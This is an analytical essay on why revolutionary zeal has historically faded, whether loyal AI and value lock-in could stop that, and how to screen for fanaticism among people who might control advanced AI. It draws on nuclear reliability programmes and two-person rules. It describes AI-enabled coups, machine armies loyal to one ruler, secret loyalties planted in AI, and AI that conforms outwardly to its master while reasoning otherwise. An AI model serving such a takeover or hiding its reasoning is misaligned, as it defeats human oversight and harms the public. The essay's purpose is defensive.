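### Thermidor

This cooling is usually called Thermidor, after the month in the French revolutionary calendar when Maximilien Robespierre, the leading figure of the Reign of Terror, fell from power. On 26 July 1794 he told the National Convention that there were conspirators among its members and refused to name them. Any deputy could have been next, and the deputies had him arrested the following day, 9 Thermidor, and guillotined the day after. In the seven weeks before his fall, the authorities had executed about 1,400 people in Paris. They executed about a hundred of his supporters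 within days of it, and then executions in the city nearly stopped.

Some of the men who brought Robespierre down had been as bloody as he was. Joseph Fouché had overseen mass executions in Lyon, and Jean-Lambert Tallien had run the Terror in Bordeaux. Both had reason to think Robespierre meant to punish them for it. They acted mainly to save themselves, and some of the plotters probably expected the Terror to continue without him.

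The historian Crane Brinton turned this episode into a general pattern in *The Anatomy of Revolution* (1938), which compared the English, American, French and Russian revolutions. Moderates govern first, radicals push them out and rule by terror, and then the radicalism subsides in a Thermidor. But Brinton had only four cases, and the American Revolution never had a real Terror. He dated Russia's Thermidor to 1921, when Lenin let peasants sell their grain on the market again. Eight years later Stalin began forcing them into collective farms, and when the book appeared his police were shooting hundreds of thousands of people. Anyone can save the theory by calling this a relapse, but then we can't use the theory to tell when a revolution's radical phase is over.

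### After Stalin and Mao

Stalin died on 5 March 1953. Within about a month, his heirs had announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners and had dropped the case against the doctors he had accused of murder. His former secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, pushed through much of this. The others feared that Beria would use the police against them, so they had generals arrest him in June and had him shot in December.

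After that, Soviet leaders mostly stopped killing one another. Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes in 1956, and when several rivals tried to remove him the next year, he sent one to Mongolia as ambassador and another to manage a power station. His colleagues removed him in 1964 and gave him a pension.

Soviet records show about 680,000 death sentences for political crimes in 1937 and 1938, and about 2,600 in 1939, after Stalin himself had ended the mass arrests. The records leave out many victims, including some 22,000 Polish prisoners whom his police shot in 1940, which makes it harder to say how quickly the killing fell. But the drop was still enormous, and it came fourteen years before he died. His death mainly removed the danger that he would start again, as he seemed to be doing in his last months.

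China followed a similar course. Mao died on 9 September 1976. Less than a month later his successor, Hua Guofeng, arrested Mao's widow and three of her radical allies, with help from the commander of Mao's bodyguard. By the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, was the leading figure. Deng's son had lost the use of his legs in a fall from a window while Red Guards were holding him. The new leaders restored purged officials to their posts, let families farm their own plots, and in 1981 formally condemned the Cultural Revolution. Most of its killing had ended by about 1971, five years before Mao died.

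Neither the Soviet nor the Chinese government became gentle. Soviet troops killed about 2,500 Hungarians in 1956. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (Levitsky and Way, 2022) cites an unpublished study which found that violent repression of Soviet protests fell sharply only in the mid-1960s, after the founding generation had died. In China, veterans of the Communists' Long March of the 1930s were still alive in 1989. They saw the Tiananmen Square protests as a fight to the death and helped unite the leadership behind a crackdown that killed at least hundreds of people. China's harshest birth-control campaign also came after Mao, though its motives were more technocratic than revolutionary. In 1983 alone, officials had about 20 million people sterilised, many by force.

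### Killing that grew after victory

The Nazis grew more violent in power, though their concentration camps might have suggested the opposite in 1935, when they held fewer than 5,000 prisoners, down from tens of thousands in 1933. Hitler and Himmler chose to expand the camps, and the regime went on to organised pogroms in 1938, mass shootings in 1941 and death camps soon afterwards. Even as it was losing the war, in the spring and summer of 1944, Germany and its Hungarian helpers deported more than 400,000 Jews to Auschwitz in about eight weeks.

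The Khmer Rouge took Cambodia's capital in April 1975. Their prison at Tuol Sleng took in roughly 2,000 people in 1976 and more than 6,000 in 1977, many of them members of the movement. The foreign minister, Ieng Sary, admitted years later that the leaders had invented the conspiracies they were punishing. Some officers who feared the next purge, including Hun Sen, who later ruled Cambodia for decades, fled to Vietnam. They could not remove Pol Pot by themselves, and returned in 1979 with a Vietnamese army.

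Mao launched the Cultural Revolution seventeen years after his victory, partly because he thought his more moderate colleagues were abandoning the revolution. Officials who become less fanatical can therefore provoke a founder who is still alive to revive the revolution.

Even the death of North Korea's founder, Kim Il Sung, in 1994 changed little. His son and then his grandson succeeded him, and a law passed in 2020 allows the death penalty for distributing South Korean films and television dramas. The family has kept its power and its doctrine for more than seventy years, perhaps because each ruler has chosen an heir whose only claim to office is the doctrine.

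### Lasting and staying fanatical

Revolutionary regimes tend to last. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) compares them with other authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015. Levitsky and Way count 355 autocracies since 1900, twenty of which came from a violent social revolution that began outside the state, destroyed it and tried to remake society. Of these twenty, 71% survived thirty years or more, compared with 19% of the rest. If the risk of collapse were constant, it would be about 1.1% a year for the revolutionary regimes and 5.4% for the others. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for wealth, growth, oil and type of regime.

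In their explanation, zeal leads to radical policies, which provoke enemies at home and abroad. Seventeen of the twenty revolutions led to war. Four of the regimes, including the Khmer Rouge, soon lost and disappeared. The others usually came out of the fighting with a united elite, a loyal army and no organised rivals. The regimes in Algeria, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau compromised early and faced less danger at first, but proved less stable.

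The surviving regimes did not necessarily stay fanatical. Mexico's revolutionary regime lasted 85 years, and for most of that time it relied on jobs and favours more than belief. Levitsky and Way describe how ambition and patronage gradually replace ideology in holding such elites together. The willingness to fire on crowds fades as the founders pass from power, but the informers and secret police remain, and a more zealous ruler could later use them again. Nazi Germany and North Korea aren't among the twenty, since the Nazis took office legally and the Soviet army installed Kim, so the figures are weak evidence about either.

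Iran is a current test, and a confusing one. Its founder, Ayatollah Khomeini, died in 1989, yet the Revolutionary Guards and their volunteer militia, the Basij, were still crushing protests thirty years later. American and Israeli strikes killed his successor, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, and a clerical assembly chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba on 8 March. By late November he had still not appeared in public, though he continued to issue written messages, including one urging the Basij to expand, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?*

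Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* describes six men, mostly from the security forces, who take the biggest decisions together. Some Tehran restaurants serve French wine, and some officials' daughters go out with their hair uncovered. However, Lister and McCluskey, in *Iran's supreme leader elevates military veterans willing to confront the US*, reported in August that six hardliners had risen to top security posts, and quoted analysts who expected more risk-taking abroad and closer policing of dissent at home. In November the president said Mojtaba had told officials to seek a negotiated settlement with the United States, according to Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?*

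Religious rules seem to be loosening while generals gain power. This may be a sort of Thermidor, a retreat from revolutionary zeal, but a government run by soldiers can be brutal even if it isn't devout. Nine months of war and crisis is also too short a time to judge.

### Why zeal fades, and whether it would with loyal AI

Founders die, and their successors may want something else. Suppose each new ruler has a one in three chance of being much milder than the last. After three successions, the chance that at least one was milder is about 70%. If medicine keeps a ruler alive indefinitely, there is no successor who might be milder.

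Colleagues who fear the next purge may also overthrow the ruler, as Robespierre's did, but fear doesn't reliably lead to a coup. Stalin purged 90% of his top officers in 1937–38, and the army never moved against him. Stalin's and Mao's colleagues waited for them to die. Plotters also need armed people who will take their side, and they would have no one to recruit if the army were made up of machines loyal to the ruler. But such an army would remove one reason for purges. Levitsky and Way report broad agreement among scholars that Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot purged mainly to concentrate power, which a ruler who already had all of it would not need to do.

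Exhaustion probably also helps to cool fanaticism. Terror needs people to inform on their neighbours and guard prisoners for years, and most people eventually want a quiet life. Machines could do this work without tiring, though the ruler himself might still tire. He might also relax, because a revolutionary elite's sense of being under siege tends to fade as real threats recede, and an all-powerful ruler would face none. This is the best reason to hope that such a fanatic would cool, but it applies only if fear was sustaining his hatred.

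Fanatics have also had to tolerate competent people whose skills they needed. According to a well-known story, Stalin's officials dropped a planned attack on "idealist" physics in 1949 after hearing that the atomic bomb depended on it. Deng needed engineers and managers because China was poor, and he was frank about how far behind it had fallen. Capable AI could replace the engineers. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that a fanatic who makes his AI share his dogmas might lose to rivals with more truthful systems. But it adds that the AI might learn to conform in front of its master while reasoning freely about everything useful, rather like the Soviet physicists.

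A ruler with no rivals would feel no competitive pressure to reform, and even rulers with richer rivals don't always reform. North Korea probably spends around a quarter of its income on its army and nuclear weapons while nearly half its people are malnourished.

Lastly, careerists replace believers. A 2023 Pew analysis found that 40% of Chinese Communist Party members believe in feng shui, which is hard to reconcile with Marxist materialism, and Althaus and co-authors guess that only 5–25% of members are true believers. This replacement takes a generation or two of ambitious young officials, so it might not happen in a regime run by AI systems trained to serve the doctrine, which would have no careers to pursue.

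Past revolutions cooled mostly because of other people: heirs, frightened colleagues, tired followers, experts, foreigners and clerks. An immortal ruler with loyal AI could do without nearly all of them.

### Lock-in

*Lock-in* is a state in which one set of values or rulers is fixed so firmly that later change is very unlikely. Past rulers tried to achieve it with constitutions, oaths and chosen heirs, but people reinterpreted the texts and broke the oaths, and heirs failed to rule as their fathers had hoped. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could make lock-in much more reliable. Computers can store a detailed record of someone's values, or even a copy of their mind, and correct copying errors almost perfectly. AI systems could then enforce those values and consult the original whenever the meaning was unclear. According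 to the paper, institutions built this way could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

A fanatic has a special reason to want his doctrine locked in, because he is certain that any change would be for the worse. He might even protect it from his own future doubts. If he has a one in a thousand chance each year of losing his faith, he is more likely than not to lose it within 700 years. But if he first orders his machines to ignore him if that happens, his change of heart won't matter.

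What gets locked in therefore depends on when a government acquires such machines. After two generations of careerists, it might lock in a dull and corrupt regime. But the founders are the most likely to have seized power by force, and if they use AI to do it, they will be able to lock in their regime while their zeal is strongest.

A regime could become permanent without controlling the whole world. Stephen Clare, writing for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, put the chance that a totalitarian regime will rule the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. Althaus agrees that total control is very unlikely, but thinks the chance that such a regime will permanently hold a significant share of the universe could be above 1%. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that no protest movement has overthrown any of the most totalitarian regimes. Foreign armies destroyed the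 Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, but they might not remove the next such regime if advanced weapons favour defenders, or if neighbours value sovereignty more than the welfare of distant strangers.

### Whether the truth would soften him

With so few outside pressures left, much depends on whether the ruler would change his own mind. One argument that he might is that fanatics rely on false factual beliefs. There was no Jewish world conspiracy, for example, and most of the saboteurs Stalin's police claimed to have found did not exist. A truthful AI could show the ruler the evidence and answer every objection, however long it took, and he would have centuries to think it over.

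Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that used specific evidence to answer the reasons they gave. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, which is impressive for a short conversation, and the effect hadn't faded two months later. However, these people had agreed to take part, and few had built their lives around the theory or killed for it.

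Althaus and co-authors reply that a fanatic may wish he were more devout, not better informed. An AI that served his idealised wishes would then have to both inform him and make him the man he wishes to be. These tasks conflict, and the result may depend on which comes first. If the AI starts with the facts, he may lose his faith before he is asked about his ideals, but if it first makes him more devout, he may become someone no fact can persuade. The ruler chooses the order, and he can also switch off an AI that upsets him.

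The essay's survey evidence suggests that this attitude is common. About 30% of Americans say they would stick with their religion if science contradicted it. In the World Values Survey, more than half of Iranians and more than 90% of Pakistanis agreed that religion is always right when the two conflict. Most of these people aren't fanatics, and believers who agree with the general statement often accept particular findings anyway, as nearly all Christians now accept that the Earth goes round the Sun. The answers therefore show that many people reject the principle of following the evidence, but they are much weaker evidence that a person would resist contrary evidence for centuries.

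### What people who left can tell us

Fanatics can lose their convictions. Megan Phelps-Roper grew up picketing funerals with the Westboro Baptist Church, an American sect that preaches hatred of gay people, and left in 2012 after arguing with strangers on Twitter. The head of Tuol Sleng, known as Duch, became a Christian in the 1990s and later confessed in court.

But only people who leave write memoirs about leaving, so we can't use such stories to estimate how often fanatics change. The stories also suggest that argument is seldom the main cause. In *Why They Leave* (2017), Mary Beth Altier and colleagues analysed 87 autobiographies by people who had been involved in terrorism. The writers more often attributed their leaving to disappointment with the group's strategy, quarrels with its leaders or burnout than to a loss of belief in its ideology, and a person can stop fighting but keep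 the beliefs.

A ruler would have fewer such reasons to leave. He can't fall out with the leader, he has no dull or dangerous duties, and he may never meet anyone who dares to disagree with him. Deng is perhaps the most encouraging case of a man who changed near the top. In 1957 he ran a campaign that punished at least half a million supposed rightists, and two decades later he helped clear most of their names. But in between, he had seen a famine and been a victim of the next campaign. Pol Pot lost power in 1979, and eighteen years later he told the journalist Nate Thayer that his conscience was clear.

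### The egoist who finds a cause

A selfish ruler could also become a believer. After a thousand years of every pleasure, he might get bored and look for something to believe in. The pharaoh Akhenaten, who inherited one of the richest kingdoms in the world in the fourteenth century BC, promoted the sun disc above all other gods and had workmen chisel the name of the god Amun off monuments. Nobody knows whether he was devout, restless or eager to weaken Amun's priests. A ruler may also take up a humane cause. The Indian emperor Ashoka turned to Buddhist ethics after a conquest that, by his own account, killed 100,000 people, and he urged the sects in his empire to respect one another.

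Some causes are dangerous because they are easier to take up than to give up, although a bored ruler's cause may be only a hobby that he would drop or trade away as easily as he took it up. Suppose an egoist becomes a fanatic after about a thousand years on average, and a fanatic gives up his cause after about ten thousand. Over a very long reign, the ruler would spend about 91% of his time as a fanatic, whichever he was at first. He would also be far more likely to lock in his values during those periods, because an egoist has little reason to care what he will enjoy in a million years.

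## Detecting fanaticism in people who seek control of advanced AI

A fanatic with AI that obeys him might never lose his fanaticism, so it would help to recognise him before he has it. The people to examine would be those who could come to direct the most capable AI, such as company founders, chief executives, generals and heads of government. Anyone among them with a disqualifying belief would have a strong reason to hide it.

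### Questionnaires

Psychologists have a questionnaire that measures something close to fanaticism. Stankov, Saucier and Knežević (2010), in *Militant extremist mind-set*, asked 2,424 people in nine countries to respond to 56 statements, drawn partly from the writings of terrorist groups. The answers fell into three clusters: approval of violence, a belief that the modern world is vile, and trust in a divine power that rewards martyrs. A later version has 24 statements, which people rate from 1 to 7.

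Furnham, Horne and Grover (2020), in *Correlates of the Militant Extremist Mindset*, gave the shorter version to 506 adults. The three scales had an internal consistency between 0.78 and 0.85, where 1 would mean that the statements in a scale agree perfectly. That is respectable for research on groups but imprecise for judging one person. On the violence scale, where the average score was 2.15, an individual's score would have a margin of error of about ±0.8 points.

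A scale can also be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Scores for divine power correlated at 0.70 with how religious people said they were, so a company that screened with that scale would mostly turn away believers. Ordinary people don't firmly reject the other statements either. In Pacific Standard's *The Potential Militant Extremist Inside Each of Us*, Saucier says students typically agree with some extremist statements and disagree with others.

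A candidate who wants the job can hide support for violence by disagreeing with every statement that favours it. People who approve of violence may even be slightly better at this. Furnham and colleagues found that people who adapt their behaviour to their audience approved of violence slightly more than others did (a correlation of 0.17).

*Discordant Knowing* (Gollwitzer, Olcaysoy Okten et al., 2022) examines how people hold a belief rather than what they believe. "Discordant knowing" means being certain of something while thinking that most other people consider it wrong or unknowable. In most of the paper's nine studies, which had 3,277 participants in total, the researchers led people to see one of their own views this way. These participants felt threatened and became more aggressive, less willing to hear contrary evidence and keener to join extreme groups. People who faced the same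 opposition but had doubts reacted less strongly, by about half a standard deviation on average. PsyPost's *New research has uncovered a psychological mechanism that underlies fanaticism* (2022) notes that nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

The study most like a screening test compared 14 Jehovah's Witnesses, whom the researchers regard as a fanatical group, with 19 other Christians. The Witnesses scored about one standard deviation higher. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a cut-off halfway between the averages would correctly classify about 69% of each group.

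But Jehovah's Witnesses refuse to fight in wars, and the Nazis imprisoned thousands of them, many for refusing to serve in the army or salute Hitler. A test that flags them is detecting what Katsafanas calls true believers, who may be harmless. It could also miss a fanatic who thinks most people agree with him, as a Nazi in Germany in 1938 easily might have.

### What a person's record can show

Colleagues see how a candidate behaves when he isn't being tested. But a 1996 review of job performance research by Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt found that two colleagues' ratings of the same worker had an average correlation of only about 0.42. If ratings of fanaticism were equally noisy, the average of ten colleagues' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.88. Averaging reduces only the errors that differ from one colleague to the next, however. If all ten share his creed, fear him or own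 stock in his company, their combined reports could be as misleading as a single one.

Colleagues also have to be free to talk. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that people leaving OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned if they didn't sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Althaus praises Piper's reporting and favours more investigative journalism, prizes and legal funds for whistleblowers, and workshops on how to spot malevolent traits. He also mentions the SWAP, a personality assessment in which a clinician rates someone by sorting statements about them, and which has a national-security edition developed with the American government. An observer's ratings are harder to fake than a candidate's own answers, though the SWAP was designed to assess personality, not ideological beliefs.

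A person's past treatment of opponents is probably the best evidence, especially if he could have hurt them and gained by it. In 1918 the Bolsheviks sent Stalin to the city of Tsaritsyn to secure grain. There he had former tsarist officers in the Red Army arrested, and some of them shot. His colleagues knew about this and still promoted him, partly because many of them approved of terror themselves. Someone who has never had power over his opponents has no such record, and a patient fanatic can treat his rivals well while he needs them.

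A public change of mind is useful evidence if it loses a person support among their own allies. Promises of moderation are weaker evidence because they are easy to make. In 1978, in exile near Paris, Khomeini told journalists that he would not govern Iran himself, and little more than a year later he was its supreme leader. A person can also replace one doctrine they treat as infallible with another, as Mussolini did when he went from editing Italy's main socialist newspaper to leading the fascists. A change of mind is more reassuring if the person gave up the old view because of evidence and still speaks decently of those who hold it.

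Great personal sacrifice for a cause is hard to fake, so it is evidence of sincerity, but sincerity does not make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King and the young Stalin both went to jail for their beliefs, and a test based on sacrifice alone would put them in the same category. It would also clear a careerist who had sacrificed nothing, who may well be less dangerous than Stalin but lacks King's virtues.

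### Screening people who handle nuclear weapons

Since the 1960s, the United States has screened the people who work with its nuclear weapons. The military's Personnel Reliability Program also covers people who work with the command systems and nuclear material, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025). The Department of Energy has a similar programme. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), 10,603 military personnel were certified under the military's programme at the end of 2016, and another 36,464 Air Force security personnel came under a separate programme.

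The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sets rules for screening people who work with nuclear weapons. Members agree to let officials review their medical, police, employment and credit records. After they qualify, their superiors keep observing them, and they must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. Officials look for debts, unexplained wealth, drug use, heavy drinking, crime, dishonesty, security violations, mental disorders and a poor attitude. Members also lose their certification if the certifying official loses confidence in them.

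Fanaticism isn't on the list. It might come up under another heading, or in the separate security clearance investigation, which does consider support for political violence. But a fanatic who was sober, solvent and punctual could do well in a programme that screens mainly for dependability.

In the 1970s and 1980s the programme removed roughly 3–5% of its members in a typical year, often for drugs, alcohol or a poor attitude. Nobody knows how many it should have removed, so the figure is weak evidence of its accuracy. No member has ever set off a nuclear weapon without authorisation, but very few may have wanted to, and locks and armed guards would have hindered those who did.

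The programme misses things. In 2014 the Air Force found that more than 90 missile officers at a base in Montana, all of whom had passed the screening, had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating. GAO reports that reviews that year found the reliability programmes too complex, and that frequent inspections had left units more concerned with preparing for inspectors than with whether their people were reliable.

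The programme's bigger limitation for this purpose is that it screens the people who carry out orders but not the president, who gives them. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

### A test with invented error rates

Suppose a much better test of fanaticism than any of these correctly identified 80% of fanatics and cleared 90% of everyone else. The two groups' average scores would have to differ by about 2.1 standard deviations, roughly twice the gap between the Witnesses and the other Christians. The table shows the results if 1,000 candidates took this test.

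| | 5% are fanatics | 20% are fanatics |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 135 | 240 |
| Fanatics among them | 40 (about 30%) | 160 (about 67%) |
| People cleared | 865 | 760 |
| Fanatics among them | 10 (about 1.2%) | 40 (about 5.3%) |

If a test given to 1,000 candidates flags four in five fanatics and one in ten of everyone else, its results depend heavily on how common fanatics are. If 5% of the candidates are fanatics, 95 of the 135 people flagged are not, because ordinary candidates far outnumber fanatics. If 20% are fanatics, only 80 of the 240 people flagged are not, but the test misses 40 fanatics instead of 10. Nobody knows the true rate among people who might control advanced AI. Althaus and co-authors guess that it is 6–12% for the world as a whole.

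The test is still useful because only about 1.2% of the people it clears are fanatics, compared with 5% of everyone tested. Whether 95 mistakes are too many depends on what happens to the people flagged. A closer look at their records would do them little harm, but a lifelong ban might ruin their careers. If everyone flagged took a second, independent test of the same quality, it would flag 32 of the 40 fanatics and only 9 or 10 of the 95 others. But the two tests together would clear 18 fanatics, compared with 10 for the first test alone.

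Faking makes the results worse. If half of the 50 fanatics had learned to answer like everyone else, the first test would catch only 22 or 23 of them. Those caught would probably not be the cleverest or most patient.

The person who ends up in control also won't be a random pick from the cleared candidates. If each of the 10 cleared fanatics were ten times as likely to try to take total control as each of the 855 others, the chance that a fanatic would try first would be about one in ten (100 out of 955).

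### Who would decide

A company's board could screen for fanaticism, but a founder may have chosen its members. A government could do it, but the head of government is one of the people who most need screening. Independent psychologists could do it, but whoever appoints them could choose examiners who would give the answer he wants.

A test for fanaticism would be especially easy to abuse against dissidents, because their refusal to back down looks like fanaticism. The Soviet authorities used psychiatric diagnosis against Pyotr Grigorenko, a general who defended the Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin had deported from their homeland. After Grigorenko's arrest in 1969, a panel of psychiatrists in Tashkent found him sane. The authorities then sent him to a Moscow institute, where a second panel diagnosed a paranoid condition with "reformist ideas", and he spent years in psychiatric hospitals.

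Democracies have also misjudged whom to trust with dangerous technology. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, a communist who had fled Nazi Germany, hid his ideology, passed British security checks and went to work on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos. He gave its secrets to the Soviet Union out of conviction. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory, citing defects in his character. His opponents had pressed the case partly because he had openly argued against building the hydrogen bomb. The government cancelled the decision in 2022, long after his death.

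People who want to stop AI development and people who want to speed it up already accuse each other of belonging to cults. Whichever side ran the screening would be tempted to treat the other side's views as a sign of fanaticism. Companies that asked about beliefs could also break the law. American employers generally can't refuse to hire people because of their religion, and California, where several of the leading AI companies are based, restricts employers' control over their employees' politics.

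Even an honest test could exclude people of firm principle. King was certain that segregation was wrong, and 63% of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of him in a 1966 Gallup poll, so he would probably have scored high on discordant knowing. An AI company that turned away everyone like him might be left with staff who would build whatever a usurper asked for. Chatham House warns of a similar problem in nuclear forces, where unquestioning obedience to procedure can keep people from using their judgment in a crisis. Major Hering's question was sensible, and the Air Force would have been safer with more officers who asked it.

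Examiners could reduce this problem by requiring all three marks of fanaticism and giving most weight to the willingness to use any means, which King lacked. They could also judge conduct instead of opinions, since other people can check whether someone threatened to ruin a colleague who disagreed with him but mostly can't check whether he is a fanatic.

### What companies and governments require

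Very little of this happens in AI. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims. Neither law requires anyone to assess the character of the people in charge.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Companies that sign it are supposed to run background checks on staff who could get hold of an unreleased model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The checks are mainly meant to prevent theft and sabotage by insiders, and a chief executive with a clean record would easily pass them.

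In September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on what they called super intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers how each company supervises its work, through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it does not address what the companies' leaders are like.

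Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tie safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic also has a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, with the power to choose most of its directors. The members could consider candidates' character, but they have no set test for it.

Acting on a judgment of character is hard even for a board with the formal power to remove a leader. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A law firm's review later concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. The dispute had nothing to do with fanaticism, but a board with real evidence against a popular leader could face the same resistance.

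In Britain, regulators must approve a bank's chief executive as "fit and proper" before he takes the job, based on his honesty, competence and finances. Neither Britain nor the United States has an equivalent test for the head of a leading AI company. Regulators have long experience with this kind of test, which could keep out known fraudsters but wouldn't detect a fanatic who was honest and good at his job.

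### When to screen and when to rely on safeguards

Nuclear forces have never relied on screening alone. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (2019) describes screening as one part of a system that also includes engineered safety features, guards and a rule that two people must act together. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) treats both stable personnel and effective safeguards on use as essential.

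The two-person rule can be surprisingly effective. Suppose again that 5% of candidates are fanatics, and that two randomly chosen people must agree to a dangerous order.

| | One person decides | Two people must agree |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 5% | 0.25% |
| Screening | about 1.2% | about 0.013% |

The percentages are the chance that everyone whose agreement is needed is a fanatic. Requiring a second person's agreement without screening anyone lowers that chance more than screening one person does, and it avoids labeling anyone a fanatic.

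However, the calculation assumes that the two people are independent, which depends heavily on who appoints the second. If a fanatical chief executive picks his own partner, the second signature adds almost no protection, and the risk goes back to about 5%, or 1.2% with screening. Dumas (2001) made this point about nuclear forces, warning that moving control from individuals to groups doesn't by itself protect against malevolence.

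Most of the effort should probably go into safeguards against AI-enabled coups, which work whatever the plotter's motive and are hard to use to label opponents as fanatics. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also considers measures of this kind more promising than political and social ones. It recommends tighter control of computing power, better information security, and giving AI systems a wise and benevolent character. Someone still has to choose that character, but developers can at least test a model thousands of times before releasing it, which isn't possible with a chief executive.

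Screening is the better use of effort where a safeguard depends on a few people nobody else can check, such as the engineers who could plant a secret loyalty in an AI system, the auditors who are supposed to find it, and anyone able to switch the protections off. They are few enough to investigate thoroughly, and most of them are applying for a job that someone can refuse them. A president or a founder with a controlling share of his company has no employer who could reject him over a test result. The most useful time to set up safeguards against such people is before they have AI systems that can replace anyone who refuses their orders.
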